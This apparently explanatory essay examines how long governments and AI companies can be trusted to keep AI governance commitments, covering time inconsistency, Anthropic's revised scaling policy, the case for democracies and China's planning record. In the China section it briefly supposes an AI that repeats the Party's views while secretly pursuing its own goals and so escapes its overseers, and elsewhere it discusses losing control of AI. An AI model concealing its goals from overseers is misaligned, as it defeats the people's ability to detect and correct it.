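# Institutional trust and the durability of national leadership in AI

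## What it means to rely on a government or company for decades

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) usually give the leading role to a national government, a private developer, or a body run jointly by several countries. The work lasts decades and includes writing safety rules, deciding how fast to build more capable systems, and keeping to those decisions when they become expensive. Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

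Voters decide whether to support a national AI programme, pension funds buy shares in AI developers, engineers choose employers, and small countries accept rules written by larger ones. They all act now, based on a government's or company's promise to guide the technology for twenty years or more. How far they can rely on that promise depends partly on durability, the ability of the government or company and its commitments to last through changes of leader, crises and new incentives. Political stability, public trust in institutions and pressure for short-term profit all affect durability.

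### Capability, trust and stability

"Leading" in AI can mean having the best models, or it can mean steering, which is setting and enforcing the goals, limits and pace of development. An actor can do one without the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no national government was publicly known to run a frontier AGI project, yet the United States government can block a company from developing or selling a product. A company with the best model may steer very little if rivals are close behind, because they can sell whatever it declines to sell.

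Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on a government, regulator or company, which surveys can measure. Trustworthiness is whether the institution does what those people expect, which takes both competence and willingness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded only when the trusted party is trustworthy. People can therefore have good evidence for trusting an institution that is not trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, describes misplaced trust "on a colossal scale" that damaged millions of lives, businesses and families.

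Political stability means a low chance that a government or regime falls by violence or unlawful means. Policy continuity, the survival of a particular rule or programme, is separate. Reeves (2015), in *Ulysses goes to Washington*, points out that most nations suspended their own deficit and debt rules during the crises of the preceding years, without any change of regime.

### Why an honest promise can fail

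A promise can fail even when its maker is sincere, competent and far-sighted, because a plan that is best when announced may no longer be best for its maker when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the standard account of it is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

"Rules Rather than Discretion", a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, uses the example of a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it will never pay for levees. Builders expect it to pay once the houses exist, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. A law against building on the plain would have given a better result. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient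 policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expect that policy have less reason to invent.

The general argument needs only two periods. A policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and everybody agrees on a measure of welfare, S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond to policy. Because people act on what they expect, the early decision x₁ depends on the later policy π₂. A policymaker who waits until period 2 and then does what is best sets π₂ so that

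∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan as seen from the start satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The additional term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision. By period 2 that decision has already been made, so the policymaker leaves the term out. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker considers the whole future at every step, so myopia does not explain the omission. The result also doesn't require a greedy ruler or a divided public. Stokey (2003) observes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it holds even in a society of identical households.

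A company might promise to stop training any AI model that passes a danger threshold until safeguards are ready. Because of this promise, engineers take jobs there, rivals copy the policy, and legislators may decide that binding rules can wait. These early decisions are x₁ in the model. Some years later, an AI model reaches the threshold. The company already has the engineers and the goodwill, all the losses from stopping are still to come, and its rivals are not stopping. Its managers may sincerely conclude that continuing is better, even for safety. Anyone who foresees this will discount the promise from the start.

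In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, arguing that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since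 doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The two-period model fits other parts of the story less well. In the model, no new information arrives between announcement and action, whereas Anthropic (2026) explained the revision largely by what it had learned. It said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The old policy also had an escape clause, which by its second version allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company rewrote its policy because it learned something or because its incentives changed, since it would give reasons in either case.

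People who had relied on the pledge objected anyway. In the discussion under Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one commenter wrote that people had based career decisions on it, and another argued that a promise its author can change at any time is no commitment. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied that a policy of such a new kind was always likely to change dramatically, and that critics had given few specifics about who promised what.

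### What makes a commitment credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the one who made it would lose something by breaking it or would find it hard to break. Reeves quotes a test that the visible gain from breaking the promise must be smaller than the visible gain from keeping it. If embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking a pledge to pause AI development, the pledge passes this test while the company would lose little by pausing. It fails once a pause would make the company lose its place among the leading developers, which is likely to be when the pause matters most.

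North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, identify two ways for a ruler to become believable: building a record of keeping promises, or accepting rules that prevent breaking them. In England, the Stuart kings extracted "forced loans" and repaid them unpredictably. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the people who held the wealth. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, which North and Weingast read as lenders' new confidence in repayment. This is another case where continuity and stability differ, since the promises became firmer after a king was overthrown. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more bodies a veto can improve credibility, but that whether it does depends on the structure of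 partisan interests. A veto presumably gives lenders little protection if the people who hold it would gain from default.

No government can bind itself completely, because it can repeal its own laws. Reeves therefore ranks independent institutions as the strongest commitment device, followed by public goals and then formal advice. The usual model is the independent central bank. Congress could take back control of the Federal Reserve, but doing so would severely damage market confidence and sharply raise borrowing costs. Reeves knew of no government that had retaken control of its central bank.

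AI has few comparably strong ways of holding governments and companies to their promises. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so having one no longer depends on a company's goodwill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which he called the key step for making promises about the pace of development verifiable. Evaluators cannot punish a company for breaking a promise, but nobody can hold it to account unless the breach is detected.

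Binding commitments also have drawbacks. Reeves warns of over-commitment, in which a government ties policy too tightly to one approach and loses flexibility and accountability. AI changes so fast that a rule left unchanged for twenty years may well be a bad one.

### How the three factors work

Leaders who may soon lose power have less reason to keep long-term promises. North and Weingast note that early modern rulers had reason to honour debts while they expected to borrow again, but that when war threatened their survival they discounted the future heavily and often defaulted. Suppose that keeping a promise brings a ruler one unit of benefit in every later year in power, and that the chance of still being in power a year on is always s. The expected later benefit is s/(1 − s), which is 19 units when s is 95% and 3 units when s is 75%. A one-off gain of 5 units from breaking the promise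 would therefore exceed the benefit of keeping it only for the less secure ruler. Ordinary elections also shorten leaders' horizons, though less severely. Reeves quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, as saying that political horizons often extend "only until the next election". New leaders may also discard their predecessors' rules, and the damage can begin early because, in Kydland and Prescott's account, a change of administration immediately alters what people expect and therefore what they do.

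Long-term policies tend to require sacrifices before they bring benefits, and people who distrust the government are less likely to support them. Blinder's example is fighting inflation, which raises unemployment well before it brings stable prices. A deliberate slowdown in AI would similarly delay products and medicines now to lower the risk of catastrophe later. People who expect the government to abandon the policy halfway, or to run it badly, have good reason to refuse the early sacrifice. Their refusal then makes the government more likely to abandon the policy, even if their doubts were unfounded.

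Profit pressure makes it harder for a company to hold back. One form of it is short-termism, which means giving up larger long-run value for results that show soon, and researchers have studied how often managers give in to it. Competition can have the same effect even on a patient company. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it to such a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argues that competition can reward care, because recruits favour responsible employers and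 rivals then copy them. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's current leaders are willing to hold back, but it was their discretionary choice, so outsiders can infer little from it about their successors.

### The arithmetic of survival

Small yearly risks add up over decades. If an actor has the same chance h of reversing a commitment each year, the commitment lasts 20 years with probability (1 − h)^20.

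| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

A commitment with a 90% chance of lasting 20 years has a yearly risk of failure of only about 0.5%. A plan that depends on several commitments is less likely to last. If a plan needs both a government's safety law and a company's charter to hold, and each has an independent 5% risk of failing each year, the chance that both last 20 years is about 13%. These yearly risks are illustrative, but researchers can estimate real ones from how long laws and executive orders have lasted.

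The risk that a government or company will abandon a commitment is concentrated around elections, successions and funding rounds, when people with new aims or new claims on the money arrive. If the annual risk is 1% in ordinary years and 20% in the first year of each four-year term, a commitment has about a 28% chance of lasting 20 years. A constant risk with the same average would give a similar chance, 31%, but here most of the risk falls just after elections. The commitment has a 97% chance of surviving the three ordinary years of a term, so surviving them is almost no evidence that it will survive the next election.

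An institution's age is better evidence when the institution has been through such tests. An observer might think a new institution equally likely to carry a 2% or a 10% yearly risk. If it survives ten years, the observer should put the chance that it carries the 2% risk at about 70%. This is one reason to prefer old institutions to new ones, but it assumes the future will test them in the same way as the past. Bostrom expects governance structures to come under great strain as AI approaches the point of rapidly improving itself, because the stakes rise while everything around the institutions changes. On that view, h would rise just when the commitment was most needed.

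### Four answers

Writers on AI governance give four main answers to the question of whom to rely on. Some choose constitutional democracies, where courts and legislatures can hold a leader to a rule. Amodei shares at least their central fear, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Others prefer states that plan far ahead, whose leaders do not face a competitive election every few years. Bostrom favours companies under settled property law, arguing that this law is older and better tested than any body invented for AGI. Advocates of sharing control among countries doubt that one country can do the job, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The four groups disagree about whether elections correct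 bad policy or interrupt good policy, and whether a constrained leader is more believable than one who is free to stick to a plan. They also disagree about whether a state that seizes a company is a greater danger than a company that yields to its investors, and whether rivals can keep an agreement that each would gain by breaking. Underlying these disagreements is a dispute about how soon AI will transform the world, since an actor's reliability over twenty years matters less if that happens in five.

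## The case for constitutional democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei have made the best-known case that the United States and its allies should lead in AI. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *the free world must prevail* calls an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead perhaps the only hope of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Four months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, until rivals found joining more attractive than competing. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a world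 in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about who should build advanced AI. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner predicts a government-led AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and thinks it is the only sane option, though he expects it to look more like defence contracting than nationalisation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei would leave development to private companies and give the government power to block models that fail safety tests. Both rely on the same institutions to restrain whoever ends up with the power.

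### The premises

Both writers expect advanced AI to decide who is militarily dominant. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people while defeating the world's fourth-largest army. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If so, some government will probably hold overwhelming power, and it matters which one could hold it most safely.

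Proponents mainly fear that an authoritarian government would make its rule permanent. Amodei observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Automated weapons would not refuse, and AI surveillance could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Aschenbrenner adds that no past dictatorship lasted forever, but that an obedient robotic army and police force could end the risk of coups and uprisings. The result would be lock-in, in which rulers, values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time, and nobody could later undo the government's mistakes.

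Democracies are supposed to be safer because they can undo their mistakes. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". The most familiar are a free press and elections. Journalists can show that a policy is failing, and voters can remove the leaders who persist with it. Amodei similarly argues that repressive governments survive partly by using censorship to keep people from realising how many others share their discontent.

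The last premise is that courts and legislatures can bind rulers. Aschenbrenner calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted inherited institutions over newly designed ones. Aschenbrenner writes that the American military could already seize power, but that constitutions, courts and officers' refusal to obey illegal orders have prevented it. He says the special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's board, which fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

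A country can satisfy some of these premises and fail others. Its elections might be honest while its courts are too weak to restrain the winner, or its press might expose a failure that neither party wants to fix.

### England after 1688

The historical evidence for the premise about courts and legislatures comes largely from North and Weingast's study of the English Crown. After 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and judges became harder for it to dismiss. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by 1739. These limits helped the government because it could now borrow enough to fight long wars against France.

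Later economic historians have questioned how much of this the constitution explains. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars, and that they moved together with Dutch rates. Peace and generally cheaper credit therefore probably explain some of the fall to 3%. They also found that Britain borrowed more cheaply than European countries with weaker property rights, so the institutions may have mattered in the long run. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, found no sign that 1688 changed private returns on capital. Stasavage's point that the value of a veto depends on partisan interests is another reason for doubt.

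Together, these studies support a weaker claim than North and Weingast's. Constitutional limits can make a government's promises more believable, but creditors may watch the government's conduct for decades before they charge it less interest. A new AI safety agency in an old democracy might have to wait as long for rivals and allies to rely on it. The English lenders also had seats in Parliament, whereas many of the people whom a reckless AI programme would endanger live abroad or are not yet born, and have no vote on whether a government keeps its word.

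### Backsliding in the United States

The most obvious objection is that the United States may be losing the institutions on which the argument depends. Carothers (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, describes "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader concentrates power in his own office. Under President Trump, he writes, the White House has asserted control over independent agencies, the civil service and the military, pushed Congress aside, attacked courts, and punished media organisations, law firms and universities that criticised it. He considers the resulting dysfunction and weakening of democratic norms the worst in more than a century. If he is right, the damage affects the argument's premises about courts and legislatures and about a free press.

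The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on tariffs gives some support to each side. The justices rejected President Trump's use of an emergency-powers law to impose many of his tariffs, so a court did bind the executive on a policy he cared about. According to Carothers, Trump then insulted the justices who had voted against him and immediately looked for ways around the ruling.

Carothers also describes a loss of competence. The administration cut the staff of the National Security Council by about 80%, left more than a hundred ambassadorships vacant over a year into its term, and closed the country's foreign aid agency without consulting Congress. Career officials who fear punishment are less willing to give candid advice, which a government steering AI would badly need. Carothers expects the lost expertise to take a long time to rebuild, even if later presidents try.

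His essay concerns American power in general, and it relies more on examples and judgement than on measurement. He also says he hasn't found a general rule about political systems. He writes that autocracies may be better at imposing short-term pain for a long-term goal, but he sees no sign that the concentration of power in Washington is bringing that benefit. His evidence is a reason to trust the United States less than Aschenbrenner did in 2024, but it doesn't show that an autocracy would be safer.

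Amodei accepts part of the objection. He ranks democracies second among the actors he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party, and says safeguards in some of them are already eroding. In his January 2026 essay, he compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which a body needs but which can also attack it. He would therefore forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. His later policy proposals would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, perhaps give judges or a legal panel an off switch for such weapons, and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. Most of these measures would need legislation from Congress, which Carothers describes as sidelined.

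Aschenbrenner looks to allies for another check on the American government. His model is the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against others without each other's consent. Japan and South Korea are essential to the chip supply chain, so they could withhold supplies from an American government that broke the rules. The check would work only if they stayed in the coalition and were willing to do so. Carothers reports that Canada, Germany and Britain have already responded to reversals in American strategy by reducing their reliance on Washington.

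AI itself may also weaken the old checks. Aschenbrenner counts generals' refusal of illegal orders among the institutions that have lasted for centuries, yet he also predicts armies of machines that cannot refuse. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that states gave ordinary people power because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and that AI may end this need. So the argument that autocrats will no longer need human cooperation also applies to elected leaders. This makes the centuries-long record of democratic restraint a weaker guide to the future. It also makes proposals such as the judicial off switch more important, because a law would have to replace soldiers' willingness to refuse illegal orders.

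### Whether changeable policy is a weakness

Carothers distinguishes the ordinary policy shifts that follow an election from the larger "lurching" that severe polarisation causes. His main example is Iran. Obama signed a nuclear agreement, Trump abandoned it, Biden tried to restart talks, and Trump in his second term went to war and then sought another agreement. Any government negotiating with Washington has reason to fear that the next president will discard any agreement they reach. American executive orders on AI have also changed with the presidency.

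A constitutional democracy has to be able to abandon policies to correct its errors. A critic could conclude that such a country cannot keep to any plan for twenty years, but being able to abandon policies can be an advantage when nobody knows which ones are right. Amodei reports learning this from Anthropic's safety policy. When a company sets a list of requirements in advance, he writes, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A law with the same faults would be harder to correct.

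A simple model shows when being able to change policy helps. Suppose an AI policy is either good or bad, and voters review it every four years. At each election, they replace a bad policy with a good one with probability c, and a good policy with a bad one with probability r. In the long run, the country has a good policy a fraction c/(c + r) of the time. The table uses invented values for three kinds of system.

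| System | Replaces a bad policy (c) | Replaces a good policy (r) | Time under a good policy | Chance that a given good policy survives five elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters usually tell good from bad | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Each party scraps the other's work | 60% | 60% | 50% | 1% |
| Policy never changes | 0% | 0% | Depends on the first choice | 100% |

Being able to change policy helps in the first system because voters drop bad policies more often than good ones. In the second, voters change policy even more often, but the country does no better than it would by tossing a coin. Polarisation pushes a country from the first system towards the second, because a new government may scrap a policy simply because it was the other party's. A system that never changes policy beats the first one only if its founders had more than a 75% chance of choosing correctly and the right answer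 stays the same as the technology develops.

Even in the first system, a particular good policy has only a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. That is acceptable to citizens who mainly want sensible AI policy most of the time, but not to an ally that gives up its own AI programme in return for an American promise, because the ally needs that particular promise to last. Error correction is therefore a reason to expect good policy in general, but not a reason to expect that a specific commitment will be kept.

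Democracies can partly remedy policy instability by making a few rules much harder to change than the rest. In England after 1688, ministers changed, but Parliament still had to consent to any change in the debt. The case for democracies depends on the procedures for correcting policy staying similarly stable, even while policies change. An attack on courts or on the running of elections therefore weakens that case more than any single reversal on AI policy.

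Bad policies also take time to correct. In the first row of the table, they last nearly seven years on average. Amodei worries that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress may need to act. Later voters could do little about an irreversible mistake made in that time.

### The danger of racing

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West races to AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. In his view, researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner will probably lose control of what it builds. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, both sides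 lose as soon as either one builds AGI.

Tegmark wants each country to pursue "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. Developers would have to show with numbers that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow. Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that if tool AI simply means controllable AI, the proposal is to build AI safely, without explaining how. Another asked what the United States should do if China refused to cooperate.

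Aschenbrenner had already proposed a large national lead as a different answer to the danger of losing control. He argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safer and still keep its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. He thinks a treaty would be too unstable, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. But a large lead improves safety only if the leader can use it to pause, and an American company that pauses loses ground to its American rivals however far behind China is. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Western companies would have to coordinate, which is one of his reasons for wanting a government project. Without some form of coordination, export controls that hold China back would do little to make American developers more careful.

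Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think humans are to keep control of AI. One commenter on Tegmark's essay wrote the chance of permanent authoritarian rule as the chance that humans keep control, multiplied by the chance of such rule if they do. Suppose two people both put the second figure at 50%. If one of them thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, permanent authoritarian rule (45%) looks much more likely than loss of control (10%), and a democratic lead seems urgent. If the other puts the chance of keeping control at 40%, authoritarian rule (20%) looks less likely than loss of control (60%), and slowing down seems more urgent. Tegmark replied that even people who fear dictatorship more should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it, because both countries could continue with powerful but controllable systems and deter each other as they do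 today.

Tegmark's argument does not undermine most of the case for democracies, because AI that nobody controls would be equally dangerous under any kind of government. But it is a strong objection to the part of the entente strategy that calls for scaling quickly.

### Who benefits from the race story

Some critics suspect that AI companies promote the idea of a race because they profit from it. Tegmark suggests that calls to scale quickly may come from a wish to avoid regulation, and notes that tobacco and oil companies also came up with creative arguments against regulation. The AI news site The Decoder reports that other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The site also mentions objections to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

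The first accusation fits Amodei's record poorly, since he backed the disclosure laws in California and New York and now wants binding tests for the most powerful models. The second is harder to dismiss, because mandatory tests probably burden small competitors most and chip controls hold back Chinese competitors. But Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power, and Aschenbrenner's plan would take final control away from AI company executives. A financial interest in a conclusion is a good reason to look for support from people without that interest, though it does not make the conclusion false.

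The premise about rivals needs the most support. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objects to giving such power to the American military. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. He infers the danger from its record at home, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of dissent in Hong Kong.

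## The case for states with long planning horizons

Aschenbrenner fears what China's leaders would do with AI that obeys them. Someone could share that fear and still think China is more likely than the United States to keep AI under control, or to follow one policy for twenty years. A state without competitive elections might be more patient because no election interrupts its plans. It might also control its companies more firmly, and its leaders might have better aims than elected ones. The evidence that such states are patient and control their companies is considerably better than the evidence that their leaders have good aims.

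China is the main example of a state with a long planning horizon because it is the only one whose AI developers are close to the frontier. Admirers of long-term planning also cite Singapore, where one party has won every election since 1959.

### Why a party that wants power might restrain AI

Victor Shih, a political scientist who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, made the argument about control in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without developing the brakes at the same time.

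Shih thinks the Communist Party wants brakes on AI because it fears that someone, perhaps even a Party member, will use the technology to take its power. Its leaders also worry that an advanced system could "take off" and undermine their authority. He therefore expects the Party to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop an AI system. He is almost certain that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, already has someone who can shut its systems down, since every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

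This argument requires that the Party value power above growth, that uncontrollable AI threaten its power, and that officials recognise the threat in time to act. The Party need not care about humanity. Shih gives good evidence that the Party values power above growth, and the Party's censorship system shows that it can station people inside companies. It is much less clear that those people would recognise an AI that was becoming uncontrollable. When Patel asked what would make them shut down an AI, Shih's example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. An AI that repeated the Party's views while pursuing its own goals might not alarm them.

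The Party also has no reason to restrain AI it can control. A system that reliably tracked dissidents or tested officials' loyalty would strengthen its rule. Shih's argument therefore appeals mainly to people who fear uncontrolled AI much more than permanent authoritarian rule.

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much more someone would have to fear losing control of AI than permanent authoritarian rule to prefer a Chinese lead. Suppose humans have a 40% chance of keeping control under an American lead and a 50% chance under a Chinese one. If they keep control, suppose the chance of permanent authoritarian rule is 20% under an American lead and 80% under a Chinese one. The overall chance of a free future is then 32% under an American lead and 10% under a Chinese one, while the overall chance of permanent authoritarian rule is 8% and 40%, respectively. If a free future is worth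 1 and loss of control is worth 0, the Chinese lead is better only if life under permanent authoritarian rule is worth more than about 0.69. If Chinese brakes on AI worked well enough to give humans a 70% chance of keeping control, that threshold would fall to about 0.38.

Competition could also weaken the restraints on AI development in China. Shih says that Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, cares about technology mainly because he wants to beat the United States. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the government encouraged large Chinese companies to adopt its model, and they did so as fast as they could. Chinese officials who want to slow down may face much the same argument as their American counterparts, that the other side will not wait.

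### The capacity to carry out a plan

A patient government also needs officials who can carry out its plans. McBride's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025) argues that a capable civil service will help decide which countries lead in AI, because governments may have to double their energy supply or manage an economy disrupted by AI. McBride describes China's digital government as very effective and popular, although citizens of an authoritarian state may not tell pollsters what they think. Electricity is one of the main things large AI systems need, and Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

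Shih explains that China's state banks will lend to a company in a strategic sector even if it never makes money, provided that officials confirm it can produce what the government wants. This lending protects long projects from the quarterly pressure that American companies face, but it also keeps bad projects going. Tianjin has a district of empty office towers nicknamed the "New Manhattan". He Lifeng, the official whom Shih holds responsible for the city's property bubble, later became a vice premier. Shih estimates that local governments, which paid for much of the country's building, owe 120% to 140% of GDP.

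It is also doubtful how much of China's success in AI came from planning. Graylin, who has spent 35 years in technology businesses in China and the United States, describes Chinese developers as fierce rivals. He says they released their models openly for commercial reasons, such as to attract researchers or sell cloud services, and that neither the Chinese nor the US government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025. But he adds that the Chinese state can still direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips. *Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) describes a similar disagreement among scholars of AI governance, some of whom think central direction helps a state pool resources and keep standards consistent, while others think it slows innovation and concentrates power.

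### China's AI policy since 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its national AI plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials were also to draw up the first AI laws and ethical rules by 2025. China still pursues the 2030 goal, which is the best evidence that it can keep to a long-term plan.

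China's crackdown on technology companies is the best evidence of state control. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. In 2021 they fined his other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), pulled the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. During 2022, as the economy slowed, officials began to promise technology companies their support. By early 2025 Xi Jinping was meeting technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, and urging them to move faster.

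A government that can subdue its largest companies within months could probably also stop a dangerous AI project. But the 2021 crackdown made the government's promises to investors less believable. This is another example of time inconsistency, because the state has less reason to support companies once they have invested and grown large. Investors who remember the crackdown may hold back even when the government sincerely wants their money.

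China regulated generative AI early. Its internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final rules took effect that August. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final rules asked them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy and exempted research that was not offered to the public as a service. Both versions required AI output to reflect "core socialist values". Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and notes that the government reviews models before their public release.

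Policy then shifted towards using AI throughout the economy. The government announced the "AI Plus" programme in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council set targets for the adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the programme. The Party's guidance for that plan also called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in fields such as computer chips, and for better AI laws and ethical rules.

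In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, who had been limited to weaker chips. Chinese developers were short of computing power, yet their government made them seek approval to buy the H200. Graylin (2026) cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China.

The refusal mainly shows a commitment to making chips at home, though some observers take it as a sign that China is willing to slow down. It is better evidence of China's priorities than a speech, because it delayed the country's AI development. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably have bought every chip it could. China's leaders may expect AGI later, or they may care more about self-sufficiency than speed, but neither would make them cautious about dangerous AI. The delay will end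 once Chinese chips are good enough.

| Area | What stayed constant | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| National goal | Becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 | More emphasis on using AI across the economy |
| Technology companies | The Party's power to intervene | Punishment from 2020 to 2022, then encouragement |
| AI output | Political limits on what the public sees | Softer final rules in 2023 than in the draft |
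| Chips | The aim of self-sufficiency | Approval needed for chips that companies had been eager to buy |

Over nine years, China kept its goals but often changed how it pursued them. Someone who relied on its general direction would have done well, but might have lost a fortune by counting on how it treated a particular company. Xi was in power throughout, so the record does not show whether the goals would survive a change of leader.

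### Whether China would be a better steward

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe argue that China might protect the world better than the United States would, because its leaders already take global dangers seriously and speak of humanity's "common destiny". They also doubt that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down. Chinese courts have ruled against employers who dismissed workers to replace them with AI, which suggests at least some willingness to give up speed for other goals.

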